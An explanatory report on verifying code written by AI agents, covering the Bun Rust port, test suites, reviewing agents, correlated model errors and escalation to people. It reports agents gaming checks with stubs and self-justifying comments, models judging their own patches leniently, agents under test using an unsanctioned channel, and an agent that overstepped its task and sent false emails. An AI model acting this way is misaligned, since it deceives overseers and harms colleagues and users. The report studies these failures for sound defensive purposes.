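Randomly generated programs exposed other faults. In an earlier post, Regehr (2026) cites results from Csmith and YARPGen, tools that generate programs for testing compilers. Claude's compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These programs are deliberately awkward, so the compiler probably fails less often on ordinary code. But the agents had worked on the fixed test suites until they passed, so a 99% pass rate on those suites doesn't show how often the compiler fails on other code.

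New random programs are better evidence, provided there are enough of them. If a fault affects a proportion *q* of programs, the probability that *n* random programs all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one program in 1,000, testing 100 random programs will miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 programs.

Carlini warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily take passing tests as proof that the work is finished, which is seldom true. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he worries about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

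### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by its creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate Bun from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Bun was ported from Zig to Rust so that a fixed check would do work that had depended on careful people. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory by hand. Bun kept crashing because it used memory it had already released, and leaking because it never released some memory. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that use released memory, and Rust releases most memory automatically, which prevents many leaks.

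Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Agents then drew up a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and he tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. About 50 dynamic workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. They ported 535,496 lines, excluding comments, for about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year.

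At first, none of the new code worked. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped by package and file and distributed to the agents. The agents then worked through crashes in Bun's individual commands, followed by failing tests. Two days after the first full run of continuous integration, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner also learned that some limits have to be enforced rather than just written into agents' instructions. Two minutes into the main translation, agents were using Git commands that disrupted each other's uncommitted work. He had Claude add a ban on those commands to the agents' instructions, and the work continued. Some tests, however, started about 10,000 processes or used gigabytes of disk space. He said these needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", and he had the operating system limit their memory and processor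 use. The limits he lists did not cover disk space, and the machine still ran out of it and crashed several times.

### What Bun's tests could establish

Bun's tests were unusually well suited to checking the port. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. They also existed before the port, so they couldn't contain misunderstandings that the agents introduced while translating. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

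Agents can also get tests to pass by weakening them. When a Hacker News commenter, xiphias2, suggested that this had happened, Sumner replied that the merge had changed 28 test files but had not deleted any of them, skipped existing tests or removed their checks. The merge also added five inactive tests to track known bugs. One existing test had to change because Rust used less memory for nested data. The test expected Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the new version could read it, so the test now uses 200,000. A person or a model had to recognise that the test had failed because the program had improved.

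The port passed every test on all three platforms before Sumner merged it, but he later counted 19 known regressions, all of which he says the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line performed an operation and checked its result. Zig always ran the operation, but Rust removed the whole line from release builds. The team's own builds worked, but some users' pages stopped updating correctly during development.

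In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. Evidently no test had reached it, and the error remained even though two reviewing agents had checked every translated file.

The tests showed that the new version of Bun behaved like the old one in the cases they covered. They couldn't show that it was free of old bugs, which a faithful translation preserves, or that its code was easy to maintain. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) names code quality as the main problem Kelley's team saw in Bun. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the tests don't measure code quality, so passing them doesn't show he is wrong. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe",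 where Rust's compiler does not give its usual guarantees.

The stricter language did help. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

After the merge in May, he waited to release the new version until the team had run 11 rounds of automated security review and tested the code that reads files by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Anthropic began shipping the new version inside Claude Code in June. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the public release on 20 August, with 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the established program that Bun is meant to replace. Because those tests came from another project, they could expose assumptions that Bun's own team had built into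 its tests.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others can repeat the method if they have an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Anthropic reports that its developers ported ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines within a month, though the company sells the models they used.

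### How one project accumulated rules

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that started without a finished program to copy. Over 12 weeks, a software engineering professor had Claude build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He read almost none of the code. When a failure recurred, he treated it as a sign of a missing rule and either added a check to detect it or changed the design so that agents could no longer make the mistake.

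For example, he first had a group of agents check that the program's components stayed within their boundaries. The code eventually outgrew an agent's context window. The checks became expensive and inconsistent, and the structure of the code deteriorated. He then recorded the components and their boundaries in a form that ordinary software could read, and replaced the checking agents with fixed analyses, one part of the program at a time.

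In another case, workers kept breaking rules that nobody had told them about. They fixed their changes after a check failed, but this wasted time and tokens. The harness now looks up which rules apply to the files in a task and adds them to the worker's brief.

Davis and colleagues catalogue 41 mechanisms in ten families. Some ration the machine's resources among agents, and others check commits or record what changed. When a failure came back despite one mechanism, the professor added another. The largest stack has 14 layers and handles common failures between the coordinating agent and its workers. Written instructions alone were not enough at this scale, because an instruction that agents ignore in only one commit in 1,000 would still fail about 19 times over the repository's 18,662 commits.

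The product had 420,000 lines, and the supporting material, including tests, analyses and documentation, had 1.16 million. Claude did the implementation, so the professor probably read little of the code, including the code in the checks. Some of the checks may contain the misunderstandings of the agent that wrote them.

The case doesn't show how many defects remained or whether 14 layers were better than five. It covers one expert, who co-wrote the study, using one company's models. When he applied the rules to two smaller projects, the work started faster, but new kinds of failure still appeared.

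### What fixed contracts between agents catch

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tests a product that checks each handoff against a fixed contract without using a language model. The contract sets rules such as price limits, required fields and values that must stay the same. In a simulated insurance claim, the correct payout was €810 but an agent passed on €1,310, and Maat stopped the run before payment. It also caught a changed policyholder number and a product listed at three different prices. It would not catch a false statement that breaks none of the contract's rules.

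Elina works for the company behind Maat. The first version of the study reported improvements in all six simulated workflows, including one for software development. Elina withdrew that claim after an audit found that some scoring programs had counted any early stop as a prevented defect, even when nothing was wrong.

The corrected comparison includes only pairs in which the run with Maat either finished or stopped because of a verified defect. In those pairs, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows but only 0.8% in software development. Elina attributes the smaller gain to the software agents repeatedly returning to the original specification, which gave them other chances to correct an error.

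A manual review of all 94 stops found that 45 had caught a planted defect, 13 had caught another real defect, one was a reasonable request for help, and 35 were false alarms. Most false alarms occurred because state left over from earlier trials made the checks stricter than intended. In eight cases, Maat treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing information. When Elina counted every stop without a verified defect as failed work, results were worse with Maat in four of the six workflows, including software development.

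A misconfigured check produces the same error every time, so the fault is easier to reproduce and repair. Until someone repairs it, the check will keep blocking sound work. A team that adds automated checks should therefore test them on sound handoffs as well as faulty ones. Elina has corrected the misconfigured checks and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported new live runs.

### Passing a check without doing the job

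Agents may satisfy a check in an easier way than its author intended. When Sumner told his agents to get every package to compile, they replaced functions with errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. In this case, the reviewing agents' judgement made up for a weakness in a fixed check.

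The professor's accessibility project had a similar problem. Some documents passed the standard accessibility checkers but no longer meant the same as the originals. For instance, a checker can confirm that a picture has a written description, but it would also pass a description of the wrong picture. So he built stricter checks based on the accessibility standard itself.

Tests are also unreliable when the same agent writes both the tests and the code. Suppose a library charges a late fee after 30 days, and an agent takes this to mean 30 working days. It writes the function that way, along with a test that expects no fee on day 35. The test passes, and more tests based on the same misreading would pass too. A separate agent given the same ambiguous brief might also misread it.

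A test's expected result needs to come from somewhere other than the code's author. It can come from an older version of the program, as with Bun, or from another program, as with GCC. For new features, a person who knows the requirement can write the important examples before the agents start, or an evaluating agent can operate the running program and compare it with the specification. Keeping some tests hidden, as Cursor did with its SQLite test suite, makes it harder for agents to tailor the code to those tests.

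These sources of expected results were unusually good for Bun and the C compiler because both projects reproduced existing behaviour. Most feature requests have no older version to compare with, so their tests can only be as good as someone's description of what the feature should do. Writing that description takes some of the time that the agents save.

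## How far a supervising agent's verdict can be trusted

Teams often rely on a reviewing agent's judgement where fixed checks are not enough. The judgement is most trustworthy when the agent can demonstrate a fault. An approval is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have overlooked the same fault as the agent that wrote the code, and other models may overlook it too.

### Why finding a fault can be easier than writing correct code

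A worker has to get everything right, but a reviewer needs to find only one fault to reject a change. Suppose a change must meet 20 requirements and the worker gets each one right 98% of the time. It will get all 20 right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a bad change has three faults and the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each, it will notice at least one 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

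In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou uses this argument to explain why he lets agents review his pull requests although he doesn't trust any one of them. He has several agents look for faults in each change from different angles, and he also relies on automatic checks that he has read himself and on his own final review. He acknowledges that he can't prove the agents catch more than he would alone.

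The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model generates answers and how well it verifies them, and models aren't always better at verifying. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that much work on self-correcting models assumes that verification is easier, and cites cases in which models generate better than they verify. In its own experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at verifying only during one phase of their exposure to the facts.

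A reviewer can often prove a claim about code by running it. If it claims that a large discount produces a negative price, it can write a test that places such an order, and a failing test is good evidence even if the reviewer's reasoning was poor. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) measures a verifier that runs code and judges the result. On 119 security tasks in five programming languages, its fixed rules gave the right verdict 97.54% of the time. Adding a model as a final judge raised this to 98.68% and cut missed vulnerabilities from 2.62% to 0.17%. With GPT-5.2, the full verifier cost $0.085 per example, compared with $1.227 for having the model judge the source code. But the researchers supplied the test inputs, so the figures measure how well the verifier recognises a successful attack, not how often it can devise one.

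A team has more reason to trust a reviewer's findings than its approvals, because a single test can demonstrate a fault but no single test can demonstrate that a change has none. If a change has only one fault, a reviewer can check many other things and still wrongly approve it.

There is little reason to trust a supervising agent's verdict when the fault is a missing requirement. Suppose a worker builds a tool that exports customer records, exactly as briefed, but nobody told it that a contract forbids exporting some of them. The reviewing agent has no test that would fail. Danjou's own examples include a customer who left because of an earlier version of a feature, and an agreement in a chat to leave a module alone before a release. Poor design is also hard to demonstrate, because code can work perfectly today and still make every later change slower.

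*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review without an independent specification repeats the code author's errors. It cites an industrial trial in which basing reviews on human-written specifications increased developers' adoption of the suggestions by 90.9%, though adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were right. It also cites research in which models given more elaborate instructions more often misjudged whether code met written requirements.

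### How often current reviewers are right

The benchmarks of known bugs don't show how often reviewers flag sound code. In November, Shen, Zhang and Wang measured both these false alarms and missed bugs (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of every patch showed that 55 were wrong. Three current Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the repository and write and run their own tests.

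| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even at high effort, the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected the patch in 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (41%) and in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%).

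Wrong patches were rarer in the data the sample came from, where about 16.7% of the Django patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the stricter ones. At that rate, accepting only the patches the reviewer approves would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 89%, but about half of the rejected patches would be correct. The improvement may well justify a review costing about nine cents, the average for Opus, but an agent's approval isn't enough to justify merging a change to a payment system.

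Some of the labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Without those patches, the study no longer shows that high effort reduces wrong acceptances in any of the models. The same ambiguity affects real reviews, since a reviewer can't reliably enforce a requirement that people interpret differently. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose harness has an agent review every push, so their finding that no setting makes a strong gate goes against their commercial interest.

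Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review code that describes digital circuits. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but rejected 22% of the correct designs. A team that applied either study's error rates to its own code could be badly wrong about which kind of mistake to expect from its reviewer.

### Why more reviewers may not help

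If reviewers made mistakes independently, a team could make misses as rare as it liked by adding reviewers. This stops working when some defects are invisible to all of them, for example because every model learned the same outdated rule about a library. Let *s* be the share of defects that no reviewer can see, and let *q* be the share of the remaining defects that each reviewer misses. The share that all *n* reviewers miss is

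*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ

With *s* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3, one reviewer misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of defects. The table compares what happens as the team adds reviewers with what would happen if their errors were fully independent (0.37ⁿ):

| Reviewers | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot | Missed by all, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
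| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.005% |

A second reviewer is still very useful, but a fifth adds almost nothing, and no number of reviewers brings the misses below 10%. A team that assumed that reviewers miss defects independently would expect three reviewers to miss 51 of 1,000 defects, when the real number is 124.

Two reviewers' results give a rough estimate of *s*, though real reviewers don't divide defects so neatly into visible and invisible ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language functions, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one pair of reviews, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 (62.5%) of the 56 that Opus found. If GPT-5.4 was equally good at finding every visible error, its 64 finds were 62.5% of the visible errors, so about 102 were visible. The other 48,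 or 32% of the 150, would be the shared blind spot.

This estimate is probably too high, because some errors are merely hard to find and Song's automatic matching may not have credited every correct finding. But the two reviewers both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and none of them found anything in 19 of the samples (12.7%). Adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the overall score, because the second model mostly found the same bugs and added its own false alarms.

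### How similar models' mistakes are

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

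Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since accurate models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what similarity does to a judge. Simple agreement would exaggerate the similarity of good models, which agree often just because they are usually right, so the researchers built on a measure that subtracts chance:

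*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *κ* = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

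Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without using an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Similar models may also be more accurate, which could explain the higher scores, but controlling for accuracy only reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

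In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared each one with models of similar ability from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Teams that buy the best model from each of several companies may therefore get opinions that are less independent than they hoped.

The models in those two studies are now old, but the pattern persists. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

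*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The 1.4 measures how much statistical information the three votes contain and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. Voting did add little in this test, though. The judges averaged about 92% accuracy, and their majority reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority did worse than the average judge, with 68% accuracy compared with 71%.

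Using leading models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Error correlations averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but a weak judge can make very different mistakes and still be too inaccurate to help. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three best models reached without them.

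A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. Unclear grading rules may explain part of this, since every judge could have read them in the same literal way. None of these studies tested code review directly, so their percentages can't be used as values of *s* in a software project.

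### Whether models go easy on their own work

When the same model writes and reviews code, it has the same blind spots in both roles. It may also rate its own work too generously, as the evaluator in Anthropic's three-agent system did at first. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* to find out what triggers this leniency. In one experiment, models wrote patches for reported bugs and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one that presented the patch as a user's submission.

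When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a correct patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than an incorrect one. The chance fell to 89% when the model rated a patch in the same reply in which it wrote it. The bias mainly raised the ratings of incorrect patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch containing an unsafe change that a planted comment had prompted them to make.

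Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model had just produced it. More reasoning did not consistently help. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's patches can therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own. Starting the review in a fresh session takes very little effort and removes this problem, but not the shared blind spots. The models in the experiment, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are no longer current.

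A supervising agent that reviews code in a fresh session may still prefer a familiar style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose between its own solution to a short programming exercise and one by DeepSeek, without knowing who had written them. It preferred its own 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, acting as judges, also preferred Claude's solutions, but only 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. After the researchers normalised the code to remove surface differences, such as documentation, none of the judges showed a significant preference for its own work. Before normalisation, DeepSeek, which writes terse code, had preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

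### Whether a different model is a better reviewer

Many teams have one company's model write the code and another's review it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and produced a final version, but could not run anything. The table gives the share of problems solved:

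| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT's failed drafts and broke 5 working ones. GPT repaired 3 of Claude's failed drafts and broke 13 working ones. Only 10 of Claude's drafts had failed and 106 worked, so even a fairly careful reviewer could easily have broken more drafts than it repaired. GPT improved its own drafts considerably but made Claude's worse, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from having a different model as reviewer. The relative ability of writer and reviewer fits the results better.

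In the best pairing, Claude reviewed GPT's drafts, which cost $0.443 per problem and solved 89.7%. Claude working alone cost $0.226 and solved 91.4%, so a team with access to both would have done better to let Claude write the code. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing faults from the effect of rewriting code. A reviewer that had to demonstrate a fault before anyone changed the draft might have broken fewer working programs.

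Song's experiment separates them better, because the reviewers only listed errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Opus found 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the two models came from different companies. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

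Opus in a fresh session scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the code alone, but GPT-5.4 scored far higher on tutorials. The study has serious weaknesses, which Song acknowledges. Nobody checked the automatic matching by hand, and the records of the Opus reviews don't include the model's raw output.

Reviewers from other companies also produced their own kind of false positive, caused by gaps in their knowledge. Song roughly classified 9.4% of their false positives this way. Most often, the reviewer had claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

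Variation between single runs can easily be mistaken for a difference between models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that two runs of the same design scored 15 and 20 out of 24, and warns against inferring a model-family effect from its own one-off comparison. It also withdrew its main result after a statistical correction. In Yang and colleagues' larger test, three different models found no more bugs than three reviews by one model, which is better evidence that mixing models adds little by itself.

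A weaker reviewer saves money, but its approval may mean very little. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another's answers to very difficult exam questions, then marked some answers as high-confidence based on the exchange. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the high-confidence answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest. When Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6, they were right 7.1 points less often. Haiku could only challenge answers it partly understood, and it accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

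On a different set of science questions, replacing a small verifier with a much stronger one left the accuracy of the high-confidence answers unchanged at 97.3%. But the accuracy of the other answers fell from 90.7% to 80.0%, so the stronger verifier's low confidence was a better sign of a real mistake. A weak reviewer can check code more easily than exam answers, because it can run tests written by someone else.

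### Who checks the supervisor

A team that doubts its reviewing agent can add another agent to check the reviews, but it will have the same doubts about the second agent. If both are language models, they share blind spots, so the second will miss some of the same errors. Eventually the team has to rely on something other than a model's opinion, such as a known answer, the behaviour of the running program or a person who knows what the change is for.

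Disagreement between reviewers can show that at least one of them is making mistakes, even when the correct verdicts are unknown. Suppose one reviewer approves 80 of 100 changes and another approves 30 of the same 100. They must disagree about at least 50, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one reviewer has made 25 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm that finds every set of error rates consistent with the judges' answers. But if both reviewers approve the same 80 changes, their agreement doesn't show whether they are both correct or making the same mistakes.

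The reasoning also depends on knowing how the reviewers reached their verdicts. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents under test had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Reviewers with separate roles may still influence each other, so the harness has to control and record what passes between them.

#### The coordinating agent as a single point of failure

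A coordinating agent can undermine several reviewers at once. If it leaves a requirement out of the brief it gives to the worker and three reviewers, all four may agree on the wrong feature. It can also discard good findings. If specialist reviewers report 90% of serious defects and the coordinating agent wrongly drops a tenth of those reports when merging them, the team sees only 81% of the defects. Reviewers should therefore receive the original request as well as the brief, and the harness should keep the findings that the coordinating agent removes so that somebody can check a sample of them.

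Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, warn that concentrating control in highly capable agents can worsen safety problems. They also cite evidence that multi-agent systems are easier to manipulate than a single model, because a defective component can affect the rest. Splitting the coordinator's job among several agents therefore replaces the first risk with the second, unless those agents check each other against separate evidence.

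#### Persuasive reports

A worker's handoff report can influence the reviewer's verdict even when the code stays the same. If the report describes a change as thoroughly tested, the reviewer has a reason to stop checking, whether or not the claim is true. Yang and colleagues found that authors' descriptions misled reviewers in much the same way.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests whether an author's explanation affects a judge's verdict by giving the judge identical code with and without a long note justifying it. A team can run the same test on its own reviewer. Because models' answers vary between runs, the team needs to run each version several times and compare how often the reviewer approves. If the note changes that rate, the reviewer is judging the explanation as well as the code.

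#### Verification that comes too late

Some verdicts can't be checked until months later, when a memory leak brings down a server or a simple change turns out to need a rewrite. Until then, the reviewer's record looks better than it is. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 40 of 50 defective changes. If only one of the 10 missed defects has caused a visible problem after a month, the team knows of 41 defects, including one the reviewer missed. The reviewer's miss rate then appears to be 2.4% instead of 20%.

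By the time the other nine faults appear, the team may have switched to a new model, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how well the new one reviews. Other code may also depend on the faulty changes. Automatic methods still often fail to identify the step that caused a problem. When faults surface slowly, a team can't wait for them to appear in production before judging how good its reviewer is.

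### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Under the formula for shared blind spots, a different source of evidence can reduce missed defects more than another opinion can. In the example with three reviewers, 12.4% of defects got through. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would reduce this to 10.7%, while a check that caught half of the defects invisible to the models, and no others, would reduce it to 7.4%. Fixed tests can catch such defects if their expected results come from an independent source.

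Using a reviewer from a different model family is a less certain remedy. It's worth trying if the second model is at least as good a reviewer as the first. A team can test whether the variety helps by comparing how many defects the two models find together, with one review each, and how many the better model finds in two reviews.

#### Hiding information from the reviewer

Teams can hide from the supervising agent who wrote the code, the conversation that produced it and the worker's arguments for it. Khullar and colleagues' results support reviewing in a fresh session, and *Style, Not Self* suggests that removing recognisable formatting and comments reduces self-preference. But removing comments takes away information, so it makes most sense when a model has to choose between several solutions.

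Song withheld the requirements from some reviewers, on the theory that they would then examine the work itself more critically. Scores rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker models and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4, but Song didn't test these changes for significance. A reviewer without the requirements also can't notice that a feature is missing. Withholding the author's messages isn't enough to make a reviewer reliable. The reviewers in the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues never saw the messages of the agents that wrote the patches, and they still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

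#### Planting known defects

A team can find out how often its reviewer misses defects by planting known faults in some sound changes, sending them through the normal review and counting how many of the faulty ones the reviewer stops. It also needs to include unaltered changes as controls, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test of a system that writes scientific software. The researchers planted 65 defects, with 69 sound changes as controls, and the system's checks stopped 64 of the defects. Without the reviewing agent, called the co-lead, most of the defects would have got through the remaining checks. Because a reviewer can reject a faulty change for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelt comment, the researchers also had a model check the co-lead's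 reasons. It found that the co-lead had rejected the change for the right reason in 44 of 46 cases.

With a sample this size, a single miss is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 8%. When the researchers compared eight models as reviewers, the three GPT models caught the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most controls. GPT-5.6 Sol was highest on both counts, and the researchers chose it because they cared more about missed defects than wrongly rejected controls. Most of its objections to the controls, like those of the other models, identified real weaknesses in the code or tests, so a review that wrongly rejects a control can still be useful.

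Defects planted to test a reviewer are often too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* compared real bugs in model-written circuit code with artificial ones, such as a swapped operator, in the same designs. Reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the artificial ones. A team that relied on the artificial bugs would have estimated its reviewer's miss rate at about a third of the real figure. Faults taken from the team's own past incidents should give a more realistic result. The team has to plant them in a separate copy of the code so that any the reviewer misses don't reach customers.

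Planted defects can also show whether a second reviewer is worth having, because the team knows which faults each reviewer missed. But they can't show whether the reviewers would catch a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

#### Checking a sample of real work

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of real examples with trusted labels, about 100 for their methods, to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They advise measuring again whenever the judges or the tasks change. The average correlation between all the judges' votes can hide shared mistakes. In one of their experiments, it fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while a group of judges went wrong together on a growing share of cases, so the panel would have looked more independent as it became less reliable. A team should therefore also check which examples the judges got wrong together.

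The sample also helps a team decide when the reviewer's verdict is enough. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a cheap, fallible verifier backed by an expensive, reliable one. If the cheap verifier's scores match how often it is right, the best policy is to accept work with a high score, reject work with a low one and send the rest to the reliable verifier. This policy fails when the reviewer shares a blind spot with the agent that wrote the code, because the reviewer gives the faulty change a high score and the change never reaches the reliable verifier.

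A random sample of approved changes should therefore get the stronger check, whatever their score. In the earlier example, the reviewer passed 865 changes, 10 of them defective. Rechecking a random tenth of the 865 would find about one of those 10. That is far too few to protect users, but over several months the rechecks would give the team an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate that doesn't depend on the reviewer's own confidence.

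## Which decisions go to people

A team that doubts its reviewing agents can have people check the work, but those people will have time for only part of it. The team therefore has to decide which changes and actions need a person's judgement and what that person needs to see.

### How escalation works

Escalation needs a trigger, something for the person to look at, and a rule for what the agents do until they get an answer. Each of the usual triggers misses something:

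| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the change | A worker edits the payment code | A harmless-looking edit to a function that the payment code uses |
| Disagreement | One reviewing agent approves and another rejects | Faults that both overlook |
| Low confidence | A reviewing agent gives its own verdict a low score | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversible action | An agent asks to delete a database | Harmful actions that nobody put on the list |

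The harness can apply the rules on risk and irreversible actions without a model, by matching file names or commands against a list. The other two triggers depend on the reviewing agents' opinions. Monperrus would have people step in only when agents flag uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. Agents won't flag a problem they all miss, so the decision to send important code to people has to depend mainly on the threshold.

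A person has to decide on irreversible actions beforehand, because a later review can't undo them. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which an agent with automatic approval switched on was asked to create a button. The agent then clicked the button, connected to an outdated email agent that had no safeguards, and sent false emails to 50 colleagues. Boonstra's remedy includes a permission check before an agent uses any tool.

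Jarmak argues that checking work must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. Suppose a worker agent wants to delete a column from a customer database. If the person reviewing the request sees only "Approve migration?", they have to investigate or guess. A better request would include the exact command, the number of records it affects, the code that still reads the column and proof that the backup works.

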